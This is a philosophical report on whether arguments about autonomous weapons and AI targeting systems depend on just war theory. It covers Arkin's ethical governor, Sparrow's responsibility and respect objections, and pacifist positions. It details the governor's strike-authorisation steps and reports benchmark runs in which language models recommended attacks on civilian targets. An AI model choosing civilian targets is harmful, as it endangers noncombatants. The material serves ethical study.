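# Military AI ethics without just war theory: what pacifism, revisionism and realism imply for autonomous weapons

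## What does just war theory say, and what does rejecting it mean?

Just war theory is the part of moral philosophy that deals with when a political community may go to war and what its soldiers may do during it. Its adherents take the middle position that at least some wars are justified and that everyone who fights must keep within limits. The tradition is best known from Christianity, although the philosopher Seth Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, finds versions of it in every culture.

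Most arguments about autonomous weapons, which attack targets that no person has individually chosen, use terms from just war theory. Critics who object that these weapons cannot tell a farmer from a fighter assume that soldiers may kill fighters but not farmers. Pacifists and realists do not accept that assumption, and revisionist philosophers accept only part of it.

The version of just war theory that dominates military academies and international law comes from the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who set it out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). That year, states also adopted the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which codified many of the rules Walzer defended. Lazar reads both the book and the treaty as responses to the Vietnam War and the anticolonial wars of the period. In the rest of this report, "traditional just war theory" means Walzer's version.

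### The principles

Theorists sort the principles under two Latin headings. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to go to war, and also the decision to keep fighting one. Lazar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, lists six principles under it:

- Just cause: the war must be an attempt to avert the right kind of injury. Traditionalists accept defence of one's own state, defence of another state, and intervention to stop the very worst atrocities.
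- Legitimate authority: whoever wages the war must have the standing to do so.
- Right intention: the just cause must be the real aim, and no pretext for something else.
- Reasonable prospects of success.
- Proportionality: the good the war achieves must outweigh the harm it causes.
- Last resort, or necessity: no less harmful course would achieve the same end.

*Jus in bello* covers conduct, and here the usual list is shorter:

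- Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction: fighters must distinguish military targets from civilians and deliberately attack only the former.
- Proportionality: harm to civilians that fighters foresee but do not intend must be in proportion to the military advantage.
- Necessity: fighters must use the least harmful means that will do the job.

Proportionality and necessity appear on both lists, and Lazar uses a case of self-defence to explain how the two principles differ. Killing someone who is about to kill you is proportionate, but if you could stop them with a punch, killing them is unnecessary and therefore wrong. We judge proportionality by comparing the act with letting the threat run its course, and necessity by comparing it with the other ways of dealing with the threat.

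People have to make both comparisons before they know how things will turn out, so the natural quantity to weigh is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing twenty bystanders has an expected toll of two deaths. Most philosophers also give extra weight to harm that the attacker intends, and many allow people to give some priority to their own side. Lazar also argues that proportionality and necessity are the only strict requirements on either list, since a war that fails the other tests could still be the least awful option.

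The two proportionality principles weigh different things. A government deciding whether to go to war must judge whether the war as a whole is worth the harm it would cause. A commander planning an attack must judge whether the civilian harm from that attack would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of the 1977 protocol, and can do so without asking whether the war is just.

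### The soldier who fights cleanly in an unjust war

"War is always judged twice," Walzer wrote (quoted in The Past's *War Classics*), once for the reasons states have for fighting and once for the means they use. Philosophers call the separation of these judgments the independence thesis. It implies that an army can break the rules of conduct in a just war and follow them in an unjust one. The thesis is usually paired with the moral equality of combatants, the claim that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other whether or not their cause is just. In *How to judge soldiers whose cause is unjust*, Judith Lichtenberg recalls accepting both ideas unthinkingly for years before she began to wonder whether the justice of a country's cause must affect what it may do.

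Walzer uses Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals, as an example of a soldier who fought a bad war well, in a passage that the Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* reprints. In October 1942 Hitler ordered the immediate killing of enemy soldiers caught behind German lines, and Rommel burned the order. Walzer takes this portrait of an honourable Rommel from his biographers. The chief British prosecutor at Nuremberg, by contrast, had argued that where the war itself is illegal, nothing justifies the killing, and the soldiers who do it are no different from robbers. On that view Rommel resembles a man who breaks into a house and murders the adults but spares the children.

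Walzer replies that we praise Rommel for sparing prisoners, and that this would be very odd if we also blamed him for Hitler's aggression. In his view, the ruler is responsible for the war, and the soldier is responsible only for how he fights. This argument isn't conclusive, since someone could give the burglar a little credit for sparing the children and still call him a murderer. Walzer also admits to misgivings about generals, who are closer to the decision to go to war than privates are.

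His other argument starts from the right not to be attacked, which everyone has and can lose only through some act of their own. Philosophers call a person who has lost it "liable", meaning that an attack would not wrong them. Walzer holds that soldiers lose the right simply by fighting, because fighting makes them dangerous to others, and that civilians keep it. He uses this premise to justify both the permission for soldiers on either side to kill each other and the protection of civilians, so anyone who rejects it needs another reason why civilians may not be attacked.

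The argument does not cover civilians whom soldiers kill unintentionally, since they have lost no rights. For these deaths, as Lazar reads him, Walzer relies on a compromise: nobody can fight a war without causing some, so anyone who is not a pacifist must allow some, within the bounds of proportionality. A pacifist will see no reason to accept this compromise.

### Autonomous weapons and AI targeting systems

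All these principles apply to people who decide whom to attack. Two kinds of military technology alter that decision in different ways.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapon's sensors detect heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and that it strikes whatever matches a general "target profile", such as the outline and speed of a type of tank. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

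This definition doesn't require AI. It covers landmines and the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, but not a missile that steers itself to a target a person picked. Militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene, though the ICRC sees those constraints loosening.

On 4 September 2026, states in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, agreed by consensus to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. The group's chair called this a working characterisation and, according to a United Nations transcript of the session, stressed that it depends on what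 a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

An AI targeting system leaves the attack to people, at least formally. The ICRC classes such software among "decision support systems", tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions, including whom or what to attack. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same kind of recognition software could either control a weapon or advise a person.

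Targeting systems and autonomous weapons leave different judgements to humans. An officer using a targeting system decides whether to accept a particular proposed target. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand every strike it might make, for as long as it is active and across the whole area it covers. In practice the distinction can be unclear. An officer who approves proposals without examining them exercises no real judgement. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also points out that the agreed wording, read literally, might cover sensors and analytical software merely because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon. A targeting system could then count as part of one.

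### Three ways of rejecting the theory

Pacifists deny that war is justified. Some oppose all violence. Others, called contingent pacifists, accept that a just war is possible in principle but argue that real wars do not qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* places just war theory on a scale between pacifism and realism. The pacifist philosopher Robert Holmes complains that just war theorists usually skip the central moral issue, the mass and deliberate killing of human beings, and go on to discuss its rules. Lazar, who is not a pacifist, considers pacifism the serious challenge to just war theory and concedes that justified war may be an illusion.

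Realists deny that morality governs war. Some mean that states act on interest and prudence rather than on principles such as just cause and civilian immunity, and others mean that states should do so. Lazar's encyclopedia entry reports that few philosophers find realism compelling, and his 2017 essay offers a reason: few judgements are more certain than that it is wrong to kill children deliberately to force concessions from their government. That counts against the claim that no moral judgement applies in war, but a realist who claims only that states do not act on such judgements can accept it.

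Revisionists, led by the American philosopher Jeff McMahan, reject only part of the theory. They keep the idea of a just war and the requirements that it be necessary and proportionate, but they reject the traditional doctrine that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have the same right to kill as their opponents. McMahan holds that the standards for killing in war are those for killing in individual self-defence, and a robber does not gain a right to shoot a householder who picks up a gun. This view also contradicts the independence thesis, because it makes the rightness of an attack depend on what the war is for. Many revisionists also question Walzer's account of why civilians are immune.

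### The laws of war stay where they are

The laws of war bind states through signed agreements and long-standing practice that has become custom, so they would still apply if pacifism, revisionism or realism were true. The preamble to the 1977 protocol applies its rules to all parties regardless of the causes they espouse, and that remains the law even if combatants on opposing sides are not morally equal.

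A state's legal obligations can depend on which treaties it has joined, but a moral rule against killing civilians does not. At the September 2026 session, Turkey's delegate reminded the other states that Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol, and accepted the group's wording only so far as it reflected each state's existing obligations.

Most revisionists want to leave the law of war as it is. Lazar's *Just War Theory* explains their reasoning with an imaginary society where assault is so common that the only way to limit deaths is to legalise every assault short of murder. Citizens might sensibly keep that law, since attempts to tighten it would destroy its authority, but beating someone up would still be wrong. Similarly, soldiers and governments on the unjust side would claim any extra permission the law gave the just side, so equal rules for both may be the best lawmakers can do.

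A soldier may then face a conflict between morality and law. As Lazar sets out McMahan's view in *The Morality and Law of War*, soldiers should follow morality when it forbids something the law allows, and follow the law when it forbids something morality merely allows. A soldier may therefore be morally bound not to activate a lawful autonomous weapon, and a treaty against such weapons would bind even a soldier whose use of one would otherwise have been permissible. Lazar doubts that McMahan has justified the claim that soldiers should follow the law when it is stricter than morality. That claim requires a strong duty to obey international law, which is hard to establish when the law is vague and the institutions behind it are weak.

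### What "the case for a ban" can mean

In this debate, a ban is a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons, or at least those that target people. Someone who says the case for a ban is strong may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the others.

One claim is that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. On this view, a machine that never hit the wrong person would still wrong the people it killed, perhaps because nobody considered each death individually. Better engineering would not remove this objection. Defenders of the view have to explain what the wrong is and why it does not also apply to, for example, artillery fired at soldiers the gunners never see.

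A different claim is that the weapons have bad effects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes largely this argument for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It adds that police forces may adopt them and armed groups and criminals may acquire them. For autonomous weapons aimed at tanks, warships and other objects that are military by nature, the ICRC judges the risk significantly lower and asks for restrictions instead of a ban. These are predictions, and the weapons' performance in the field could strengthen or weaken them.

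The remaining claim, that states could agree on a treaty and keep it, is about how governments behave, and the most recent evidence is discouraging. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a mandate there without winning the argument about whether the weapons are wrong or dangerous.

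## Which arguments about autonomous weapons depend on just war theory?

Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether autonomous weapons would make war less cruel or are wrong in themselves, but both sides usually rely on the rules of conduct in war (*jus in bello*). Anyone who rejects those rules can reject the premise of such arguments, however well the machines perform. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the main objections to the weapons: they support killing without trial, take responsibility away from humans, and make wars or killings more likely. The objection about responsibility, in its best-known form, depends on *jus in bello*, but the objection about more wars does not.

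### Arkin's ethical governor

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He did not expect robots to be perfect, but he thought soldiers set a low standard, citing a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About one in ten reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging Iraqi property. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

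A soldier who cannot tell whether someone is armed may shoot first to stay alive. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until the identification is good enough. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge. Arkin also expects robots to combine information from many sensors faster than people can, and to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. He cites this as a partial cause of the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could also report violations, which might deter some.

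Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed software to apply the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It named the software the ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Programmers write the rules as constraints, either prohibitions (do not attack near a cultural landmark) or obligations (engage enemy convoys). The laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

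When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through these steps:

1. It checks the identification. The sensors supply a category, such as "combatant", with a certainty score, and the governor compares the score with a threshold chosen before the mission.
2. It tests every active prohibition. If any of them applies, the robot may not fire.
3. It looks for at least one obligation that applies. Without one the robot does not fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
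4. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the firing position that does the least harm.
5. It compares the remaining harm with the importance of the target on a five-point scale. For the least important targets it accepts no collateral damage, and for the most important it accepts a high level. If the harm is too great it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

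Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible, so that the robot or its commander can plan something else.

The laboratory tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one run, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the area where it was allowed to attack, but the governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike. The weapon data and the damage scale were invented for the demonstration. The designers also assumed that sensors would one day be able to tell fighters from civilians, which is the hardest part of the problem.

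*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes newer governors that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit reasoning about obligations, and points out that such governors judge single actions or short plans, not a system's behaviour over time.

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons assumes that the rules of *jus in bello* are the right test of killing in war, that machines can come to break those rules less often than soldiers do, and that it is right to use them if they do.

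The first premise comes from just war theory, and in places directly from Walzer. The governor's limits on harm to bystanders follow his principle of "double intention", which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths as well as not to aim at them. The independence thesis is also built into the governor, since none of its checks depend on what the war is for. Arkin says he is mostly concerned with conduct in war, and he takes it for granted that wars will continue. Without the first premise, the governor could still help an army obey the law, but passing its checks would no longer be a reason to think a killing permissible.

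The second premise is a prediction. Recent tests bear on it only indirectly, because they involve language models recommending attacks, not weapons carrying them out. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three models, all since superseded, through 90 simulated crises. Every model chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with legal dilemmas such as human shields. The best closed models mostly kept to the law, but small models suited to hardware in the field, the kind a weapon would need to work without a radio link, broke it at rates approaching 70 per cent. Explicit reasoning before the answer greatly reduced accidental violations, which gives some support to Arkin's idea of a deliberate check before firing. These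 figures don't settle his claim, which also depends on how often human officers would go wrong in the same situations.

The third premise has drawn the sharpest philosophical criticism. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. He suggests that the right standard is perfection when innocent lives are at stake, even though people seldom reach it. On this view, Arkin's argument works only for someone who thinks that only the number of civilian deaths matters. That seems right about deliberate and negligent killing, but it is less clear that every error by a carefully tested machine is negligent.

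### Who answers for the robot's crime?

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made what became the most influential argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its software correctly detects that they are surrendering but attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when there is no pilot.

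He considers three candidates:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a system that learns from experience can make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander took a risk by sending the weapon out, much as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks the comparison holds if the weapon is merely unpredictable. If the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would take the blame for decisions that he did not control.
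- The machine would be a suitable defendant only if a court could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would deserve the same concern as a human soldier, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons raise a problem similar to one armies already face with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be blamed. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer held responsible.

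Sparrow takes from just war theory the premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. This is not one of the usual *jus in bello* principles. He treats it either as a further requirement or as a condition for applying the others, since a rule against attacking civilians has to be addressed to somebody. He also defends it by appeal to respect, arguing that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. But he says this holds only "if war is going to be governed by morality at all", which realists deny.

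Part of Sparrow's argument does not depend on just war theory. He gives a consequentialist reason for his premise, which is that if courts cannot identify war criminals, they cannot prosecute them, and soldiers and commanders will fight with less restraint. Anyone who wants fewer massacres can accept that reason. But the argument then depends on evidence about how much deterrence autonomous weapons would remove, since prosecutions are already rare.

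Governments also accept a version of the premise as policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points to the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which holds military commanders to account for what they knew or should have known, but finds it difficult to extend this to autonomous weapons. The same paper cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make the state liable for what its autonomous weapons do even where no individual is guilty. That would let the relatives sue the state, but it would not meet Sparrow's demand that a person take responsibility for the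 decision to kill.

Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubts that the requirement would last. He argues that combat is getting too fast for people, enemies will jam the radio links, and a state that removes the human will have an advantage over one that doesn't. He also sees a version of the problem in AI targeting systems. If a pilot fires because software has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

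The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, replies that part of the difficulty comes from imagining the weapons as agents instead of tools. He argues that whoever launches one must still make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave properly. He also notes that an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction. He asks why armies that tolerate this should apply a stricter standard to autonomous weapons. Critics could answer that armies shouldn't have tolerated it. But the case makes it harder to claim that war is acceptable now and would stop being acceptable once responsibility became unclear.

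### A fair distribution of risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller try to answer Sparrow from within just war theory. They agree with him that larger benefits for some people cannot justify wronging others, so they cannot just repeat Arkin's comparison of death tolls.

They first deny that child soldiers create a gap in responsibility. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for what the children he abducted and armed did. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is at best negligent, and negligent people are responsible for the results. The same applies to generals and politicians who deploy machines that can't do the job competently.

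Simpson and Müller think the weapons do create a smaller gap, of a kind familiar from engineering. They give the example of a bridge with a five-ton limit. If it collapses because a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it was built properly and collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths are nobody's fault, because making it strong enough to survive would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system must have its "tolerance level", which depends on what the system is worth, how much harm its failures would do, and who would bear that harm.

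An autonomous weapon would also need a tolerance level, specifying how reliably it must attack only people who are liable to be attacked. Governments would set the level, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by failing in their duties. If they all did their jobs and the weapon still killed, say, one civilian for every hundred fighters, there might be nobody to blame.

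Simpson and Müller consider the crucial issue to be whether autonomous weapons must be perfectly reliable. The argument for requiring perfection is that the weapons shift risk from the attacking side's soldiers, who stay safely at home, to civilians on the other side, who face a new danger they never agreed to.

Simpson and Müller use an example adapted from James Lenman. Suppose that each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so 40 deaths are expected. A policy that halved everyone's risk would reduce expected deaths to 20. A second policy might reduce the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only 11 deaths would then be expected, but the policy seems unfair because it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of the others. A third policy might remove the risk for 10 million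 people and halve it for the other 10 million. Ten deaths would be expected, and everyone would be safer than before, though some would gain more than others. Simpson and Müller see nothing unfair in the third policy if no more equal policy with the same benefits is available.

Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could have the same structure as the policy that makes everyone safer. They compare the danger these weapons pose to civilians with the danger from an all-human army, not with the safety of peacetime life. On their view, the weapons are permissible only if they put civilians in less danger than an all-human army would, and if that danger is as low as technology allows. They think some weapons could meet both conditions, most obviously in the air, under water or against armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. They therefore recommend "Regulate;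 don't ban", but concede that they have not dealt with other objections, including the worry that such weapons make war too easy to start.

Simpson and Müller's argument depends on just war theory partly for the idea of liability. A tolerance level limits how often the weapon kills people it shouldn't, and those errors can't be counted without an account of who may be killed. Simpson and Müller stay neutral between Walzer's account and the revisionists', and a revisionist could use the same scheme with a different list of wrongful deaths. A pacifist who thinks that nobody in a war may be killed would have to count every death as a malfunction.

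The other is the baseline, since civilians are safer with the robots only in comparison with an invasion by soldiers, and they may say that neither should be there. Sparrow makes this point against defenders of drones who argue that local people prefer them to ground troops. He says that people who have to choose between two armed threats are being coerced, and that their preference for the smaller threat does not justify imposing it. The objection doesn't trouble someone who thinks the war is justified, because on that view the civilians would otherwise face the soldiers.

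### Respect for the enemy

By 2016 Sparrow accepted that machines might identify military targets more reliably than people can when the targets are submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area, though recognising when a crew has surrendered or is out of action would remain hard. He therefore looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold even if they never hit the wrong target.

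Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of why soldiers must not attack civilians. Nagel argues that whatever we do to another person intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject". Hostility must respond to something about the person, such as the fact that he is fighting, and he must be able to see himself as its object. Sparrow takes this to mean that a relationship exists between killer and victim even in war, and that the attacker respects the enemy's humanity by considering whether he is someone who may be killed. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody considers whether that particular person may be killed.

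As Sparrow recognises, this version of the argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and *jus in bello* does not forbid cruise missiles.

Sparrow falls back on a different claim, that sending a robot to kill someone expresses disrespect even if an officer is responsible for it. He compares this with mutilating corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is a war crime because of what it expresses. He admits that what counts as a disrespectful way to kill varies between societies, as does what counts as mutilation. His account of respect is at this point "essentially conventional". As evidence that the convention condemns autonomous weapons, he cites a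 public opinion survey that found high levels of hostility to them. He acknowledges that this makes the case against the weapons much weaker than critics might like, but thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty. Chemical weapons also became unacceptable only after a period of argument.

A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that using autonomous weapons is any more disrespectful than using the weapons armies already have. It adds that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and sending robots would kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is consistent with respect as most people understand it. Simpson and Müller expect the revulsion to fade as robots become part of everyday life. They point out that few people now think artillery is more disrespectful than killing face to face, even if it once seemed so.

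This is a serious problem for Sparrow's fallback, because a conventional objection lasts only as long as the convention. A treaty banning autonomous weapons could still help sustain the convention, just as the law against chemical weapons reinforces people's horror at them. But the ban would then partly create the wrong it is supposed to recognise, which Sparrow himself finds more than a little unsettling.

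The argument that autonomous weapons fail to respect the people they kill borrows from just war theory the premise that killing an enemy in war can be compatible with respecting him. Without that premise, as Sparrow says, Nagel's principle would rule out war altogether. For a pacifist who rejects it, using a robot makes little difference, because a soldier with a rifle already fails to respect the person he shoots. The argument then rests on widespread revulsion at such weapons, which governments can take into account without any theory of just conduct. Critics who want a firmer basis need a different argument, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument from human rights.

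### A war in which nobody dies

Jack Madock, a philosopher at the University of Florida, thinks arguments of this type pick out the wrong feature of the weapons. In *Robot warfare* (2024), he imagines an "ideal warfare scenario" in which two countries agree to settle their dispute with autonomous weapons alone, in a zone without civilians. The human soldiers stay at home, the robots follow the rules of *jus in bello*, and nobody is hurt. Both governments accept the result, as people once accepted the outcome of a duel between champions, and no tyrant comes to power because of it.

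Madock argues that a war fought with autonomous weapons in which no one dies or suffers is surely permissible, or at least better than sending people to die. Accounts on which autonomous weapons are always wrong would forbid it. He concludes that those accounts are mistaken, because death and suffering are what make war terrible.

He applies the test to Sparrow's two arguments and to a third by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. These three hold that a machine cannot make moral judgements, because no list of rules captures them, and that it does not act for reasons. They ask us to imagine a racist who joins a just war and obeys every rule, but kills out of hatred. Most people would think it wrong to send him, and the three philosophers explain this by saying that he kills for the wrong reasons. A weapon that does not act for reasons would be open to a similar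 objection.

Madock finds responsibility the hardest case because something could always go wrong, and nobody would then be to blame. He admits that stipulating that nothing ever goes wrong would beg the question. He answers that an occasional gap in responsibility is a minor drawback compared with saving so many lives.

The objection is less damaging than it looks. Sparrow's 2007 argument is that somebody must be responsible for the deaths in a war, and the ideal scenario has no deaths. His 2016 argument requires respect for human enemies, and a robot that destroys another robot disrespects no one. Madock says that the respect account would still condemn the scenario because the robots cannot respect each other, but Sparrow doesn't require them to. At most, the scenario defeats a ban on all autonomous weapons, but not a ban on those that target people, such as the one the ICRC proposes.

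Madock presents the scenario as a reason for critics to look harder for what is wrong with autonomous weapons, not as a recommendation to use them. The scenario relies on just war theory, since he stipulates that the robots keep to *jus in bello* and that the war is not unjust. But his main intuition holds without those stipulations, because a contest between machines is better than a battle between people on almost any view.

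The table lists what each argument takes from the theory and what would remain without it.

| Argument | Premise borrowed from just war theory | What is left if the premise goes |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin: robots could break fewer rules than soldiers | The rules of *jus in bello* are the right test of killing in war | A prediction of fewer civilian deaths, and a tool for obeying the law |
| Sparrow: nobody can answer for the robot's crimes | Just conduct requires someone who can be held responsible for deaths | The need to deter war crimes, and states' own commitment to human responsibility |
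| Simpson and Müller: the weapons are permissible if they lower the risk to civilians | Some people are liable to attack, and an army of humans is a fair baseline | A case for testing and licensing, with no agreed way to count errors |
| Sparrow: the weapons disrespect the enemy | Killing an enemy in war can be compatible with respecting him | Public revulsion, which may fade |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser: machines do not act for reasons | Killing in a just war is acceptable when soldiers do it for the right reasons | Doubt that machines can make moral judgements |
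| Madock: a war between robots would be permissible | A war that meets the theory's conditions is permissible | A preference for contests in which nobody dies |

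## If no war can be justified, what is there to say about autonomous weapons?

Most of the arguments in the last section assume that soldiers may kill some of the people they fight. Pacifists deny this, so it may not matter to them how accurately a machine picks its targets. But they disagree about why war is wrong, and what they can say about autonomous weapons depends on the reason they give. Bazargan (2014), in *Varieties of Contingent Pacifism in War*, distinguishes three positions:

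- Absolute pacifists think that war is wrong in itself, whatever happens in it.
- Conditional pacifists think that a war is wrong if it kills any innocent people, as every modern war does.
- Contingent pacifists think that killing innocent people could be right if nothing else would prevent something much worse, but that real wars almost never meet this condition.

Absolute pacifism is hard to defend if one accepts killing in self-defence. In *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, McMahan (2010) points out that if enough citizens of one state defend themselves and each other, their acts can add up to a war. An absolute pacifist therefore has to forbid some kind of act altogether, such as intentionally killing a human being. He counts conditional pacifists as contingent pacifists because they too would accept some imaginable wars, such as one fought entirely at sea or in outer space.

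Contingent pacifism can resemble just war theory applied strictly, but it differs in its attitude to preparing for war. Bazargan compares war to terrorism. An act of terrorism might be permissible on some very rare occasion, but no state should have a Department of Terrorism with trained staff standing by. Contingent pacifists think the same about war, so they can object to preparations for it, including buying autonomous weapons, without first deciding whether some future war might be the exception.

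### The argument from killing the innocent

Conditional and contingent pacifists argue from much the same premises, which Parkin (2017), in *Conditional and contingent pacifism*, sets out and defends:

1. War kills many innocent people.
2. It makes little or no moral difference whether the killers intend those deaths or only foresee them.
3. The duty not to kill innocent people is stronger than the duty to stop others from killing them.

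If these premises are true, an army cannot excuse killing civilians by saying it was aiming at a tank. Nor can it fight to save people unless it saves many more than it kills, and conditional pacifists think even that would not be enough.

Walzer argues that civilians may not be attacked because they threaten nobody. Pacifists usually call people innocent if they are not responsible for any wrong, and by that standard a soldier can be innocent. Some pacifists argue that most soldiers are innocent even when their cause is unjust. Many are conscripts, and those who volunteered before the war face punishment if they refuse to fight. Their governments hide or distort the facts, and even experts disagree about which wars are just. If this is right, nearly everybody who dies in a war is innocent.

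McMahan rejects this argument. He doubts that German soldiers invading Poland had no way to suspect that their war was wrong. Many Americans who fought in Vietnam believed that the war was unjust, and they could have gone to Canada or Sweden or accepted prison, which was less dangerous than combat. He also denies that a person must be blameworthy to be liable to attack. Suppose a villain will kill a man unless the man kills you. Nobody would blame the man for giving in, but McMahan thinks you may kill him in self-defence because he still chose to attack you. In his view, soldiers likewise choose to fight, knowing that their war may be unjust.

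Bazargan agrees that soldiers who take this risk can be liable without being to blame. Parkin is less sure, since it was largely luck whether a young man in 1939 was British or German. He adds that if such slight responsibility is enough to make soldiers liable, many civilians who support a war would be liable too. Lazar has raised this dilemma against revisionists.

Two pilots illustrate the premise about intention. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other bombs a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Just war theorists condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second. Parkin replies that the victims have equal reason to complain in both cases.

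McMahan thinks intention matters, and he shows what follows if it doesn't. If an army may kill ten civilians as a side effect of saving fifteen people, it may also kill ten civilians deliberately to save fifteen, which would permit a good deal of terrorism. Anyone who wants to condemn terrorism without appealing to intention has to say that killing the ten would be wrong even to save a hundred or five hundred. But then ordinary warfare is wrong too, because it rarely saves so many for each person it kills. Philosophers who think intention is irrelevant therefore have to choose between contingent pacifism, a permissive view of terrorism, and something in between. McMahan notes that two of the most influential, Jonathan Bennett and Judith Jarvis Thomson, took the permissive view, though Thomson's later work points towards pacifism.

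McMahan's main objection is to the premise that killing is much worse than failing to save. Soldiers who fire from a distance usually risk killing civilians without knowing that they will. Drivers also risk killing people, often for reasons as minor as seeing a film. McMahan argues that a duty not to kill strong enough to rule out war would also rule out driving.

Bazargan finds a gap in this argument. McMahan assumes that if killing one person is wrong even to save a hundred, then imposing a 1 per cent risk of death on one person must be wrong even to save one. That follows only if the good needed to justify a risk rises in proportion to the risk, and it might rise faster. Suppose, for example, that the number of lives that must be at stake is 100 × *p*², where *p* is the probability of killing someone. A certain killing (*p* = 1) then requires 100 lives, but a 1 per cent risk requires only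 a hundredth of a life, or a 1 per cent chance of saving somebody, so driving to hospital would be permissible even though war was not.

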